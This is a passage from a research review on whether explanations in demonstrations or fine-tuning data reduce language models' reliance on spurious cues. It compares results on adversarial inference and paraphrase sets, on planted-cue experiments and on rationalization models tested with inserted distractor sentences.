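| Retrieved by Set-BSR | 79.9 | 59.7 | 77.4 | 59.5 |

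Retrieval mostly improved accuracy on SNLI, where Set-BSR did better than explanations. On the adversarial inference sets, retrieval lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. A likely reason is that examples with similar wording also contain similar cues. For a HANS pair with complete word overlap, the most similar SNLI pairs probably overlap heavily too, and most such pairs are entailments. The demonstrations would then support the shortcut of predicting entailment from word overlap in the cases where it fails.

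The comparison shows that a higher score on ordinary data can come with a lower score on adversarial data. Whether adding explanations to retrieved demonstrations would fix this is unknown, because nobody combined the two.

### Explaining the wrong labels as well

Honda and Oka, whose method explains every possible label, started from the same human examples as He and colleagues, including the odd one about the ramp. Their algorithm has four steps:

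1. For each of the eight demonstrations and each possible label, GPT-4o writes an explanation as if that label were correct. For inference this gives 24 explanations, of which 16 argue for a wrong label.
2. Each demonstration in the prompt then consists of the input, one explanation per label, and the correct label. An instruction tells the model to consider the reasoning for all labels and choose the most valid.
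3. Given a new input x′, the model writes its own set of explanations r′ = (r′₁, …, r′_L), one for each of the L labels.
4. It then chooses the label y with the highest p(y | r′, x′), the probability of the label given the input and all the explanations.

In one demonstration, the premise says that a Florida press association's members consist of more than 300 student publications, media teams and broadcast programmes. The hypothesis is that the association has over 300 members, and the correct label is entailment. The explanation for entailment repeats the number, the one for neutral is that the premise gives no exact figure, and the one for contradiction is that the members are not individuals. Somebody might make any of these arguments, and the label shows which one to accept. An explanation of the correct label alone would not tell the model to reject the other two.

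Honda and Oka tested five models on up to 500 inputs from each test set, again with eight demonstrations and four runs. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | No explanations | Correct label explained | Every label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary) | 90.95 | 90.00 | 90.25 |
| HANS | 88.05 | 86.35 | 88.85 |
| NaN | 75.97 | 78.29 | 78.78 |
| PISP | 77.90 | 81.40 | 83.76 |
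| ST | 78.25 | 81.50 | 82.35 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.67 | 75.58 | 77.40 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 61.05 | 63.87 | 67.61 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 61.58 | 65.07 | 67.70 |
| QQP (ordinary) | 83.65 | 82.75 | 78.85 |
| PAWS | 65.15 | 63.80 | 70.85 |

Average accuracy on the adversarial rows rose from 72.3% without explanations to 74.5% with the correct label explained and 77.2% with every label explained. On HANS, the set built most directly around one known shortcut, explanations barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash started lower on HANS and improved across the same three conditions, from 73.05% to 78.25% to 85.40%.

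Explaining every label lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on QQP by 4.8 points and that of Phi-4, a smaller open model, by more than ten (from 81.10% to 70.75%). Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about seven points on SNLI. Honda and Oka suggest that a model does well on data like the demonstrations by just following their patterns, and that model-written explanations pull it away from those patterns. They also mention that many labels in ordinary inference data are debatable.

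The paraphrase results may also arise because a model that has to argue that two questions differ finds small differences more often. This would help on PAWS, where moving a few words can change the meaning, and hurt on QQP, where people treated many loosely worded pairs as duplicates. One QQP demonstration pairs "How can I be like Sheldon Cooper?" with a question about how to become like him. The explanation for "no" distinguishes asking whether something is possible from asking how to do it. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model shifted towards "no" in this way.

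Honda and Oka read GPT-4o's answers on the first round of ANLI to see what changed. In one case, the premise says that a footballer born in 1953 played nine seasons in the NFL, and the hypothesis is that he played there until he was 52. When the demonstrations explained only the correct labels, GPT-4o answered "neutral" because the premise doesn't give the years. When they explained every label, it calculated that he would have been playing in 2005, called this unlikely, and correctly answered "contradiction".

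The same habit also caused errors. In seven of 100 cases, the extra explanations turned a right answer into a wrong one. Three of these involved outside knowledge, which the task doesn't allow. For the claim that the director Rudolph Maté began directing in 1960, GPT-4o used knowledge of his earlier career to answer "contradiction", although the premise contains nothing about when he started.

Honda and Oka also repeated the comparison with Set-BSR, a retrieval method that searched up to 44,000 labelled examples. With it, GPT-4o averaged 73.4% on the adversarial sets, about one point more than with ordinary demonstrations. Set-BSR was the best method on PAWS, at 72.25%, so retrieval doesn't always fail on adversarial inputs. Explaining every label needs far fewer labelled examples (eight demonstrations and one human-explained example per label), but each answer is more expensive. GPT-4o wrote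 an average of 3.3 tokens per SNLI input without explanations, 36.5 with one explanation and 120.3 with one for every label, and the price per input rose from $0.0009 to $0.0043.

### Explained demonstrations or reasoning before the answer

As in the experiments of Si and colleagues, the gains in these comparisons could come either from the explanations in the demonstrations or from the one the model writes before it answers. A control can separate the two by keeping the demonstrations plain and asking the model to reason before answering. If that works equally well, the explanations in the demonstrations added nothing beyond getting the model to reason. Honda and Oka ran this control with GPT-4o on ANLI by adding "Let's think step by step" to the end of the prompt.

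| Demonstrations | What GPT-4o does with a new pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Answers directly | 70.67 | 61.05 | 61.58 |
| Plain | Reasons step by step, then answers | 74.90 | 65.55 | 65.99 |
| Plain | Reasons after an instruction to consider every label | 74.42 | 65.55 | 65.66 |
| Correct label explained | Writes one explanation, then answers | 75.58 | 63.87 | 65.07 |
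| Correct label explained | Does this three times and takes the most common answer | 75.96 | 65.62 | 65.53 |
| Every label explained | Writes an explanation for each label, then answers | 77.40 | 67.61 | 67.70 |

Over the three rounds, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% when it answered directly, 68.8% when it reasoned after plain demonstrations, and 68.2% when the demonstrations explained the correct label. Reasoning alone therefore raised accuracy as much as ordinary explanations did. The control varied considerably between runs in the first round, so explanations might still have a small effect of their own, but there is no sign of one in these results.

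Explaining every label did better, averaging 70.9%. Three attempts with ordinary explanations reached only 69.0%, so the extra text doesn't seem to be the reason. Telling the model to consider every label didn't help, and GPT-4o often ignored that part of the instruction and wrote general steps instead. It therefore seems to have learned a procedure from the explained demonstrations that the instruction failed to convey. This is a benefit of explanations, but it concerns how the model reasons about an input and doesn't show that the explanations conveyed which features should decide the label.

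The table doesn't include explained demonstrations followed by a direct answer. That combination would show whether GPT-4o benefits from reading explanations when it cannot write one. He and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse with explanations swapped between demonstrations than with none, but this doesn't answer the question, because the swapped explanations also gave the model bad examples to imitate when writing its own.

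The control also covers only one model and one dataset, ANLI, whose examples were written to mislead models by any means. Plain reasoning might help more or less on a dataset like HANS, which is built around one shortcut.

### Models that reason without being shown how

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. They normally do this whatever the demonstrations look like, so comparing plain and explained demonstrations should come close to isolating the effect of the explanations. Honda and Oka tested one such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Its average accuracy on the adversarial sets was 58.9% with plain demonstrations, 61.4% with the correct label explained and 62.0% with every label explained.

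This could mean that explanations help even a model that reasons anyway. But Honda and Oka give output lengths only for GPT-4o, and the smaller model may have reasoned less because plain demonstrations go straight from input to label. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison on adversarial sets with a large reasoning model, and the closest work from 2025 and 2026 uses other tasks.

In mathematics, most of the evidence suggests that worked examples don't improve accuracy. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) told models such as Qwen2.5 to reason step by step, with and without worked solutions to other problems in the prompt. On school arithmetic, the examples helped some older or smaller models but not the stronger ones. The stronger models had initially appeared to benefit because the scoring program took the last number in the output as the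 answer, while models without examples put their answer in a box, as the prompt had asked. That advantage disappeared when the researchers scored the boxed number instead.

Adding eight examples changed which errors Llama 3.1 8B made, though its accuracy stayed almost the same. Of its errors, 91 occurred in both conditions, 92 only without the examples, and 91 only with them. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a side effect of changing the prompt. A similar test on adversarial inputs would need to check which answers change, since explanations could remove one kind of error and introduce another.

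Worked examples can even make reasoning models less accurate. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families detailed solutions to problems that closely resembled each test question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for US school students, adding one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and adding three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy fell less on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

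Their example of a failed transfer resembles the problem of conveying an intended rule. A question about seating allowed two neighbouring chairs to be occupied but not three in a row. The worked solution in the prompt came from a problem that ruled out certain neighbouring pairs. The useful lesson was to list all the forbidden patterns before counting. Although the prompt explained the reasoning in full, the model skipped that step and took the wrong part of the solution as the rule, applying the constraint that no two occupied chairs may be adjacent.

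Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model compare the two problems, write down which strategies carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the worked solution. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME 2025 with this method. The method turns an explanation of one example into something closer to an instruction and gives the model no solution to copy. Some of the gain may come from the extra work on each problem, since the method takes several rounds of writing.

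*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for models of the DeepSeek-R1 type. On the 2024 competition, a single worked example gave the best or nearly the best accuracy for most model sizes, and further examples rarely helped. For three of the models, the reported improvements over direct prompting range from 303% to 467%. Gains this large suggest a problem with the direct answers, perhaps that the models barely reasoned or used the wrong format, so the comparison may not isolate what the models learned from the example.

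Reasoning before the answer doesn't help with every task either. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) covers nine benchmarks where the model must work out a pattern from demonstrations, such as how one grid of symbols turns into another. Direct answers were 5.1 percentage points more accurate on average than answers after a chain of thought, and the gap grew with the number of demonstrations. The main experiment left out o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because they can't answer directly. These tasks are more like inferring an unknown rule than ANLI is, so step-by-step reasoning may not help with ambiguous demonstrations even though it helps on ANLI.

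The best recent evidence for explained demonstrations comes from *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), in which language models estimate a patient's risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias from their medical history. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Models averaged 0.563 when they reasoned without examples and 0.648 when the prompt included a few worked cases with explanations.

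The models' explanations also changed. Adding examples shifted Qwen3-8B's focus from broad risk factors such as high blood pressure and diabetes toward specific signs such as stroke and delirium. It mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, up from 13%, and warned that other illnesses might be only background in 40%, up from 1%. Here the examples seem to have changed which evidence the model used. Reasoning at test time can't explain the difference, because both prompts asked for it. But the examples also added patients and their outcomes, so the same cases without explanations might have produced some of the shift.

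## Fine-tuning on explanations when the training data contain a spurious cue

In the prompting experiments, the models had probably learned their shortcuts well before they were given any demonstrations. Fine-tuning allows a more controlled test. An experimenter can choose which shortcut the training data will support, fine-tune one copy of a model on bare answers and another on the same examples with explanations, and compare how much each copy relies on the shortcut. Ludan and colleagues did this with planted cues and found large benefits from explanations on two of four tasks. Researchers who studied cues already present in datasets got mixed results, and explanations made the models worse under some conditions.

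### Planting a cue in the training data

Ludan and colleagues chose four tasks with two possible answers each, all from datasets that already had human-written explanations.

| Dataset | Question | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | Is this claim true? | The crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells. (True) | The Liberty Bell is famous for having a large crack in its side |
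| e-SNLI | Does the hypothesis follow from the premise? | Children smile and wave at a camera, so there are children present. (True) | The children must be present to see them smiling and waving |
| ComVE | Which of two sentences makes more sense? | On a hot day, a woman jumps into a pool in a snowsuit, or in a swimsuit. (The swimsuit) | Snowsuits are too thick to be worn in hot weather |
| SBIC | Is this post offensive? | The post about women as sports announcers (Offensive) | This post implies that women are not competent |

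They then filtered each dataset down to 1,000 examples in the same way as the username data. They used the same four cues in every dataset. An input had the "length" cue if it was longer than the median, the "present tense" cue if its first verb was in the present tense, and the "plural" cue if its first noun was plural. For the fourth cue, they computed a sentence embedding for each input and grouped the embeddings into two clusters. An input had the cue if its embedding was in a particular one of the clusters, which a person reading the data would have trouble noticing.

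In standard fine-tuning, the model learned to write only the answer. In explain-then-predict fine-tuning, it learned to write an explanation and then the answer, and during testing it had to write its own explanations. Given the claim that the kidney is the central organ for circulating blood, one such model wrote that this organ is the heart, and then answered "false". The training explanations discuss the subject of each example, such as bells or snowsuits, and never mention cues such as length or tense. People can therefore use this method without knowing what the cue is, whereas many other remedies for shortcuts require someone to identify it first.

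The main experiments used davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy on these tasks without examples was between 47.6% and 57.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had to learn much of each task from the 1,000 training examples.

### Two measures of reliance on a cue

For each method, the researchers fine-tuned one model on the skewed training set and another on 1,000 ordinary examples. Both models took the same test of 500 ordinary examples. The *accuracy drop* is the difference between them:

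δ = accuracy after skewed training − accuracy after ordinary training

δ, the score after skewed training minus the score after ordinary training, is usually negative, and values nearer to zero are better. On e-SNLI with the plural cue, davinci fine-tuned without explanations scored 91.6% after ordinary training and 69.0% after skewed training, so δ was −22.6 points. With explanations, the scores were 89.2% and 85.4%, so δ was −3.8 points.

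The second measure, *prediction-feature correlation*, compares a model's answers on the test set with the presence of the cue. Let a be the number of inputs that have the cue and get the answer it went with in training, and b the number that have the cue and get the other answer. Let c and d be the same two counts for inputs without the cue. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation for two yes-or-no variables:

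corr = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A model that answers purely by the cue scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to it scores 0. Suppose that 250 test posts contain an @ and 250 don't, and that the model calls 225 of the posts with an @ offensive and 25 of those without. Then corr = (225 × 225 − 25 × 25) / 250² = 0.8.

The accuracy drop and the correlation can each mislead when taken alone. A small drop may only mean that the model never learned the task. T5-base, a much smaller model, scored 41.4% on CREAK after ordinary training with explanations and an average of 41.6% after skewed training, so its accuracy didn't drop, but it did worse than guessing both times. The correlation also shouldn't always be zero. In the ordinary SBIC data, the embedding cluster has a correlation of 0.378 with the correct answer, so even a perfect model's predictions would probably have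 a correlation near that.

### Results for GPT-3 davinci

Each cell in the table below gives the result without explanations, followed by the result with them. The figures for skewed data are averages over the four cues.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary data | Accuracy, skewed data | Accuracy drop | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 84.2 → 85.0 | 69.1 → 79.1 | −15.1 → −6.0 | 0.540 → 0.232 |
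| e-SNLI | 91.6 → 89.2 | 71.4 → 84.4 | −20.3 → −4.9 | 0.494 → 0.179 |
| SBIC | 79.0 → 75.0 | 67.9 → 70.4 | −11.2 → −4.7 | 0.363 → 0.161 |
| ComVE | 97.0 → 95.6 | 91.9 → 91.7 | −5.1 → −3.9 | 0.140 → 0.095 |

Across the four datasets, average accuracy after skewed training rose from 75.1% to 81.4%, and the average correlation fell from 0.384 to 0.167. The 0.167 is probably a little too low, because the four SBIC correlations average 0.287, not the printed 0.161. Correcting this would raise the overall figure to 0.198, so reliance on the cues still fell by about half.

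Explanations raised accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and cue. In those 12, the correlation without explanations averaged about 0.47, and in the other four it averaged about 0.13. This makes sense, because a model that already ignores a cue has nothing to gain. With only 500 test inputs, a difference of two or three points in a single comparison could be chance, but the average gains of 10 points on CREAK and 13 on e-SNLI are too large to be chance.

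However, explanations did not always help when the standard model relied heavily on a cue. On CREAK, the standard model's answers had a correlation of 0.847 with the length cue, and explanations reduced this to 0.325 and raised accuracy from 60.4% to 80.2%. On SBIC, explanations reduced the correlation with the same cue only from 0.770 to 0.670, and accuracy rose from 50.4% to 53.4%. With the username cue, accuracy on the posts fell from 42.6% without explanations to 38.3% with them.

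Ludan and colleagues suggest that it is hard to stop a model from relying on the username cue because the model only has to detect one symbol. But they also planted a cue in e-SNLI that depends on a single word (whether the premise mentions a woman or a girl), and there explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6% and cut the correlation from 0.684 to 0.080. The form of the explanations may matter more than how simple the cue is. A model can use the @ to choose which explanation of a post to write almost as easily as to choose a label, whereas an explanation in e-SNLI usually has to connect the content of two particular sentences. Nobody has tested this directly.

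When the training data contained no planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, and average accuracy across all four fell by 1.75 points. The researchers suggest that learning to write explanations took up some of the training that would otherwise have gone to learning the answer.

### Weaker cues and larger training sets

Real datasets rarely contain a cue that matches the label every time. To test weaker cues, Ludan and colleagues added counterexamples to the skewed e-SNLI data, in which the embedding cluster appears with a label other than its usual one. The second column below expresses each correlation in terms of counterexamples, assuming that the cue is present in half of the data. The other columns give davinci's accuracy without and with explanations.

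| Correlation of cue and label | Counterexamples per 1,000 | Trained on 1,000 examples | Trained on 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 91.4 → 86.8 | 94.4 → 89.8 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 85.8 → 82.8 | 90.8 → 90.6 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 84.2 → 87.0 | 88.4 → 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 81.0 → 86.8 | 83.2 → 91.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 61.4 → 79.8 | 58.8 → 87.6 |

(For a perfect cue and 1,000 examples, the paper's main results give 70.6% and 89.2% instead of 61.4% and 79.8%. The gap between the two methods is almost the same.)

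Explanations helped only once the correlation reached about 0.8. The Bayesian calculation suggests that this is because an example that contradicts the shortcut is strong evidence for the intended rule even without an explanation. When a fifth of the examples contradict the shortcut, the labels alone largely settle which rule is right. Explanations then add little, and the model still has to learn to write them.

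In the table, fifty counterexamples without explanations gave an accuracy of 81.0%, explanations without counterexamples gave 79.8%, and the two together gave 86.8%. Somebody who knows the cue and can find fifty counterexamples may therefore do as well as somebody who explains all 1,000 examples. Explanations are more valuable when nobody knows the cue, because then nobody can look for counterexamples.

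When the cue perfectly predicted the label, models fine-tuned without explanations relied on it more after training on more data. With 4,000 examples instead of 1,000, accuracy without explanations fell from 61.4% to 58.8%, while accuracy with explanations rose from 79.8% to 87.6%. Davinci had largely ignored the present-tense cue on ComVE with 1,000 examples, but with 4,000 its accuracy without explanations fell from 93.6% to 81.6%, compared with 94.8% with explanations. On SBIC, the same cue cut accuracy without explanations from 78.6% to 65.4%, while accuracy with them hardly changed (77.4% to 77.0%). Size was not the only difference, because the researchers saved money by going through the larger training sets only once, at a higher learning rate, instead of four times.

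They also tried to repair models already fine-tuned on skewed e-SNLI data without explanations. Putting ten demonstrations without explanations in the prompt, in which the cue did not match the label, raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 79.8% and lowered the correlation from 0.494 to 0.225. Adding explanations to the demonstrations made the repair less effective, with an accuracy of 74.4% and a correlation of 0.307. The models had learned to answer immediately, so asking them to write an explanation first may have hurt their performance. When the cue was the embedding cluster, even demonstrations without explanations hardly helped.

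### Cues that datasets already contain

Planted cues give the experimenter control, but it is uncertain whether the results apply to unfiltered data. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used two unfiltered datasets: SNLI with the e-SNLI explanations, and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions such as where to get a dog if you don't have one. They fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters (two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2) on 1,000 to 100,000 examples for SNLI and up to 7,598 for CommonsenseQA. They repeated each run with five or ten random seeds to average out chance, producing over 700 fine-tuned models.

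Their models wrote the answer before the explanation (predict-then-explain), so the explanations could affect the answers only through training. The training data also included a copy of each explained example without its explanation, because this gave better results in early trials.

The researchers used a statistical test to find natural cues, counting a word as a cue if it appeared with a label significantly more often than chance. They found 3,496 cues in SNLI and only 43 in CommonsenseQA. The strongest cue in SNLI was word overlap of at least 80%, which is associated with entailment. The word "cat" also counted as a cue, for contradiction. They called the test items on which such cues point to a wrong answer the hard subset (333 items for SNLI).

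They also used three existing tests: HANS, SNLI-Hard and CAD (also called Counter-NLI). SNLI-Hard, like PICD, contains SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. CAD consists of pairs that people edited to change the correct label.

The table shows how many points explanations added to accuracy when four of the models trained on 1,000 SNLI examples.

| Model | Ordinary SNLI test | Counter-NLI | HANS | SNLI-Hard | Hard subset |
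|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +0.21 | +1.04 | +0.96 | −0.18 | +1.41 |
| GPT-2 medium | +1.12 | +0.80 | +1.42 | +0.59 | +3.61 |
| BART-large | +1.05 | +1.75 | +0.44 | +1.56 | +2.04 |
| T5-large | +0.26 | +0.62 | −1.13 | −0.10 | −0.42 |

These gains are much smaller than the 13 points that Ludan and colleagues got on e-SNLI, and several are within the margin of error. The largest gain, 3.61 points, has a standard error of 2.16. Accuracy on HANS stayed between about 50% and 54% for all four models with or without explanations, so there is no sign that explanations taught any of them to stop using the word-overlap shortcut.

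With more training data, even the small gains mostly disappeared. Explanations then lowered accuracy on SNLI-Hard and the hard subset for both GPT-2 models and BART-base, and BART-base also got worse on HANS. BART-large did not get worse. The T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every training set size, although T5-large showed a smaller gap between easy and hard items with 5,000 or more examples. Ross and colleagues conclude that "explainability can come at the cost of robustness".

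The results for CommonsenseQA were less consistent. With 1,000 examples, explanations of the correct answer raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard subset from 49.0% to 51.2%, but most of the gains on this task were no larger than their standard errors. With the full training set, explanations tended to hurt the smaller models and both T5 models. The researchers suspect that explanations helped less here because the dataset contains so few spurious cues.

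They also measured how strongly the effect of explanations on one test correlated with the effect on another, across all models and training sizes. For HANS and Counter-NLI, the correlation was only 0.271. A method can make a model more robust on one adversarial set and do little on another, so a claim that explanations "improve robustness" needs to specify the test.

### Large gains with the answer first

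A year later, in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. As in the earlier paper, the model wrote its answer before its explanation, for example "No it is neutral because the person is not necessarily training his horse." Despite the word "prompting" in the title, they fine-tuned their models, mainly T5-3B (3 billion parameters) and T0, a relative of T5 with 11 billion. They trained both on a third of e-SNLI (about 183,000 pairs) and a third of ANLI. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without and then with explanations.

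| Test set | T5-3B | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (ordinary) | 91.7 → 95.1 | 91.0 → 91.9 |
| SNLI-Hard | 84.0 → 89.7 | 83.0 → 84.5 |
| Counter-NLI | 79.3 → 88.3 | 77.2 → 78.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 74.9 → 81.8 | 69.6 → 75.6 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 58.9 → 72.5 | 53.7 → 60.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 57.9 → 74.8 | 55.0 → 59.9 |
| HANS, word overlap | 94.2 → 94.2 | 97.9 → 95.9 |
| HANS, subsequence | 46.3 → 30.3 | 20.5 → 37.9 |
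| HANS, constituent | 38.6 → 17.1 | 24.3 → 53.9 |

T0 is larger than T5-3B but did worse, probably because memory limits forced the researchers to train it with a quarter of the batch size and on shorter inputs.

HANS, the test that most directly targets one known family of shortcuts, is again the exception. In its second part, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The judge slept" from "The lawyer near the judge slept". In the third part, the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, such as "The judge slept" from "If the judge slept, the lawyer left". On both parts, explanations made T5-3B much worse and T0 much better, and Kavumba and colleagues could not say why.

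The gains on ANLI are large enough to call for some caution. With explanations, even a T5 with 60 million parameters scored 59.1% on the third round, level with the 11-billion-parameter T0. The same T5 scored only 52.5% on the first round, which is supposedly the easiest. This pattern would be odd if the model had learned to reason better about the sentences.

Some other possible causes do not fully explain the gain. Having the model begin with "Yes" or "No" before it named the label raised T0's accuracy on e-SNLI from 87.2% to 88.4%, and adding explanations raised it further, to 91.6%. The gain also did not depend on the wording of the prompt or on training with ANLI. When T5-3B trained on only 20,000 e-SNLI pairs, explanations raised its accuracy on Counter-NLI, averaged over five prompt wordings, from 76.9% to 87.8%.

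To test whether explanations stop a model from using spurious cues, the researchers gave fine-tuned T0 models the hypotheses without the premises. The model fine-tuned without explanations got 63.7% of the labels right, which is only possible by using spurious cues. The model fine-tuned with explanations got 33.1%, no better than guessing among three labels. They take this as evidence that the second model had not learned the cues at all.

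The result is striking but puzzling, because the model writes the label before the explanation. The cues in the hypothesis should therefore help it predict the label just as before, and nothing in the training discourages it from using them. Perhaps the explanation, which has many more words than the label, took up so much of the training that the model never learned to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In that case, the test would provide little evidence of what the model does when it sees both sentences.

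A second analysis is weaker. It measures how strongly each word of the hypothesis goes with a label in the training data, using positive pointwise mutual information:

PPMI(w, l) = max(log [p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l))], 0)

Here p(w, l) is the probability that word w and label l occur together, and p(w) and p(l) are their separate probabilities. For "frowning" and "contradiction", the value was about 0.1 with bare labels and about 0 when the output included explanations. But each sentence pair has the same label in both versions of the data, so "frowning" predicts "contradiction" equally well in both. The drop must come from how the extra words enter the count, and it doesn't show that a model would stop using the cue.

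### Highlighted words and inserted sentences

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied another kind of explanation, in which the model selects part of the input instead of writing a sentence. Their models have two parts, both built on BERT. The first part marks some words or sentences as the rationale, and the second produces the answer from the marked text alone. If the first part leaves out a misleading sentence, the second cannot be misled by it.

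The researchers inserted a misleading sentence into each test input, but not into the training data, and measured how much the score fell. They therefore tested whether a model can ignore a new distraction, not whether it avoids a shortcut that its training rewarded. They added "The tea looks horrible." to a positive review of a beer's appearance, and they added a statement that the "Champ Bowl 40" took place in Chicago to a passage about the location of Super Bowl 50. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after the insertion. The scores are accuracies except for SQuAD, where F1 measures the overlap with the correct answer. VIB is one of the two-part models.

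| Task | Ordinary BERT | VIB | VIB trained on human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 / 77.9 | 87.8 / 82.6 | 90.2 / 81.4 |
| MultiRC (questions on a text) | 70.7 / 63.0 | 65.4 / 63.6 | 68.7 / 63.7 |
| SQuAD (questions on a text) | 87.2 / 59.1 | 77.1 / 56.5 | 86.5 / 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 / 59.5 | 93.8 / 88.0 | not tested |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 59.3 | not tested |

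VIB lost fewer points than ordinary BERT on four of the five tasks, partly because of the problem with accuracy drops described above. On SQuAD, VIB lost less because it started from a lower score, and it still ended up below BERT. It was clearly better than BERT after the insertion only on FEVER and the beer reviews.

The model did much worse on the hotel reviews. To find out why, the researchers inserted sentences of the form "My car is …". When the adjective was "dirty" or "clean", the first part of the model marked it as part of the rationale 98.5% of the time. The task was to judge the hotel's cleanliness, and this part had learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. It then passed the misleading word to the rest of the model without much of the context that could have corrected it.

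Training on human highlights did not help, and Chen and colleagues point out that it made the drops larger. But the scores after the insertion are nearly the same with and without human highlights, so it is fairer to say that the highlights improved accuracy on clean inputs and that this improvement vanished under attack. On MultiRC, human highlights made the model better at finding the relevant sentences, but the model also marked the inserted sentence more often (58.7% of the time instead of 35.8%).

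Showing the model what to leave out did help. Chen and colleagues put two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the first part of the model not to mark them. On FEVER, accuracy after the test insertion rose from 82.6% to 87.0% for VIB and from 81.4% to 86.1% for the version with human highlights, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to those inserted in the test. For the username data, it is therefore plausible that a few explicit remarks that the @ is irrelevant would help more than many explanations that don't mention it, but Chen and colleagues didn't test written explanations.

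*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) found that inserting text changed the rationales that rationalization models selected, sometimes to words only spuriously related to the answer, while the answers stayed the same. Training the models to keep their answers stable under attack did not make their rationales much more stable.

### Why the results differ

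Differences in cue strength explain much of the disagreement between Ludan and colleagues and Ross and colleagues. SNLI contains thousands of statistically significant cues, but even a weak cue can be significant if it appears in enough examples. Suppose that a word occurs in 10,000 pairs and that 40% of them are contradictions, where a third would be expected by chance. The z-score, which measures how far a result lies from chance, would be about 14, and anything above 2 counts as significant. The word would still predict the label poorly. Explanations began to help davinci when the cue's correlation with the label reached 0.8. Most cues in ordinary SNLI data are probably well below that, in the range where explanations lowered davinci's performance by a few points. If so, the losses that Ross and colleagues found are to be expected from Ludan and colleagues' results.

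More examples made explanations more useful in one study and less useful in the other because the additional examples contained different evidence. If the cue matches the label every time, 3,000 more examples only reinforce the shortcut. In a natural dataset, a larger sample also includes more counterexamples, so a model trained on labels alone gets better evidence about the intended rule and needs explanations less.

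The studies also used different kinds of explanation. Davinci wrote a one-sentence explanation before answering and could base its answer on it. The models of Ross and colleagues answered first, so explanations could affect their answers only through training, which may be why their gains were small even with little data. The two-part models could benefit only by leaving out part of the input, which works for a stray sentence about tea but not for a cue that runs through the whole input, such as its length.

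None of this explains why Ross and colleagues' results conflict with Kavumba and colleagues'. Both groups fine-tuned BART-base on a large amount of SNLI data with the answer first, and tested it on SNLI-Hard. Ross and colleagues found that explanations lowered accuracy, while Kavumba and colleagues found that they raised it from 78.1% to 84.3%. Kavumba and colleagues also trained on ANLI, where many shortcuts fail, and began each answer with "Yes" or "No". Ross and colleagues mixed explained and unexplained copies of every example, which may have diluted the effect. Any of these differences could be responsible, and no experiment has separated them. For now, the evidence that explanations help against natural cues when the answer comes first is too contradictory to rely on.

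All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and there seem to be no comparable fine-tuning experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, so the results may not carry over. Davinci performed close to chance on these tasks before fine-tuning, so the skewed examples largely determined how it interpreted the task. A current model can already judge whether one sentence follows from another, so fine-tuning it on skewed data would test whether it replaces a rule it has already learned with an easier one. It might resist the cue without any explanations, or it might adopt the shortcut anyway because the training rewards both rules equally. A small-scale test need not be expensive, since each of Ludan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on davinci cost about $10.

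## Whether the content of the explanation matters

If explanations teach a model the intended rule, wrong or irrelevant ones should hardly help, but if they only regularise, almost any text might work. Researchers have tested this by keeping the demonstrations and replacing their explanations. In fine-tuning, bad explanations often gave part of the benefit of good ones. In prompts, explanations with invalid reasoning about the right question gave most of the benefit, while explanations swapped between examples could be worse than none.

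### Explanations borrowed from another training example

Ludan and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment on CREAK and e-SNLI, the two datasets where explanations had helped davinci most, but paired each training example with the explanation from another example that had the same answer. For instance, the true claim about the Liberty Bell would come with an explanation of why some other claim is true. The table shows accuracy after training on skewed data.

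| Dataset and cue | No explanations | Matching explanations | Borrowed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, length | 60.4 | 80.2 | 67.6 |
| CREAK, present tense | 74.6 | 80.2 | 75.4 |
| CREAK, embedding cluster | 69.2 | 78.6 | 74.8 |
| e-SNLI, length | 69.8 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
| e-SNLI, present tense | 85.8 | 88.0 | 80.2 |
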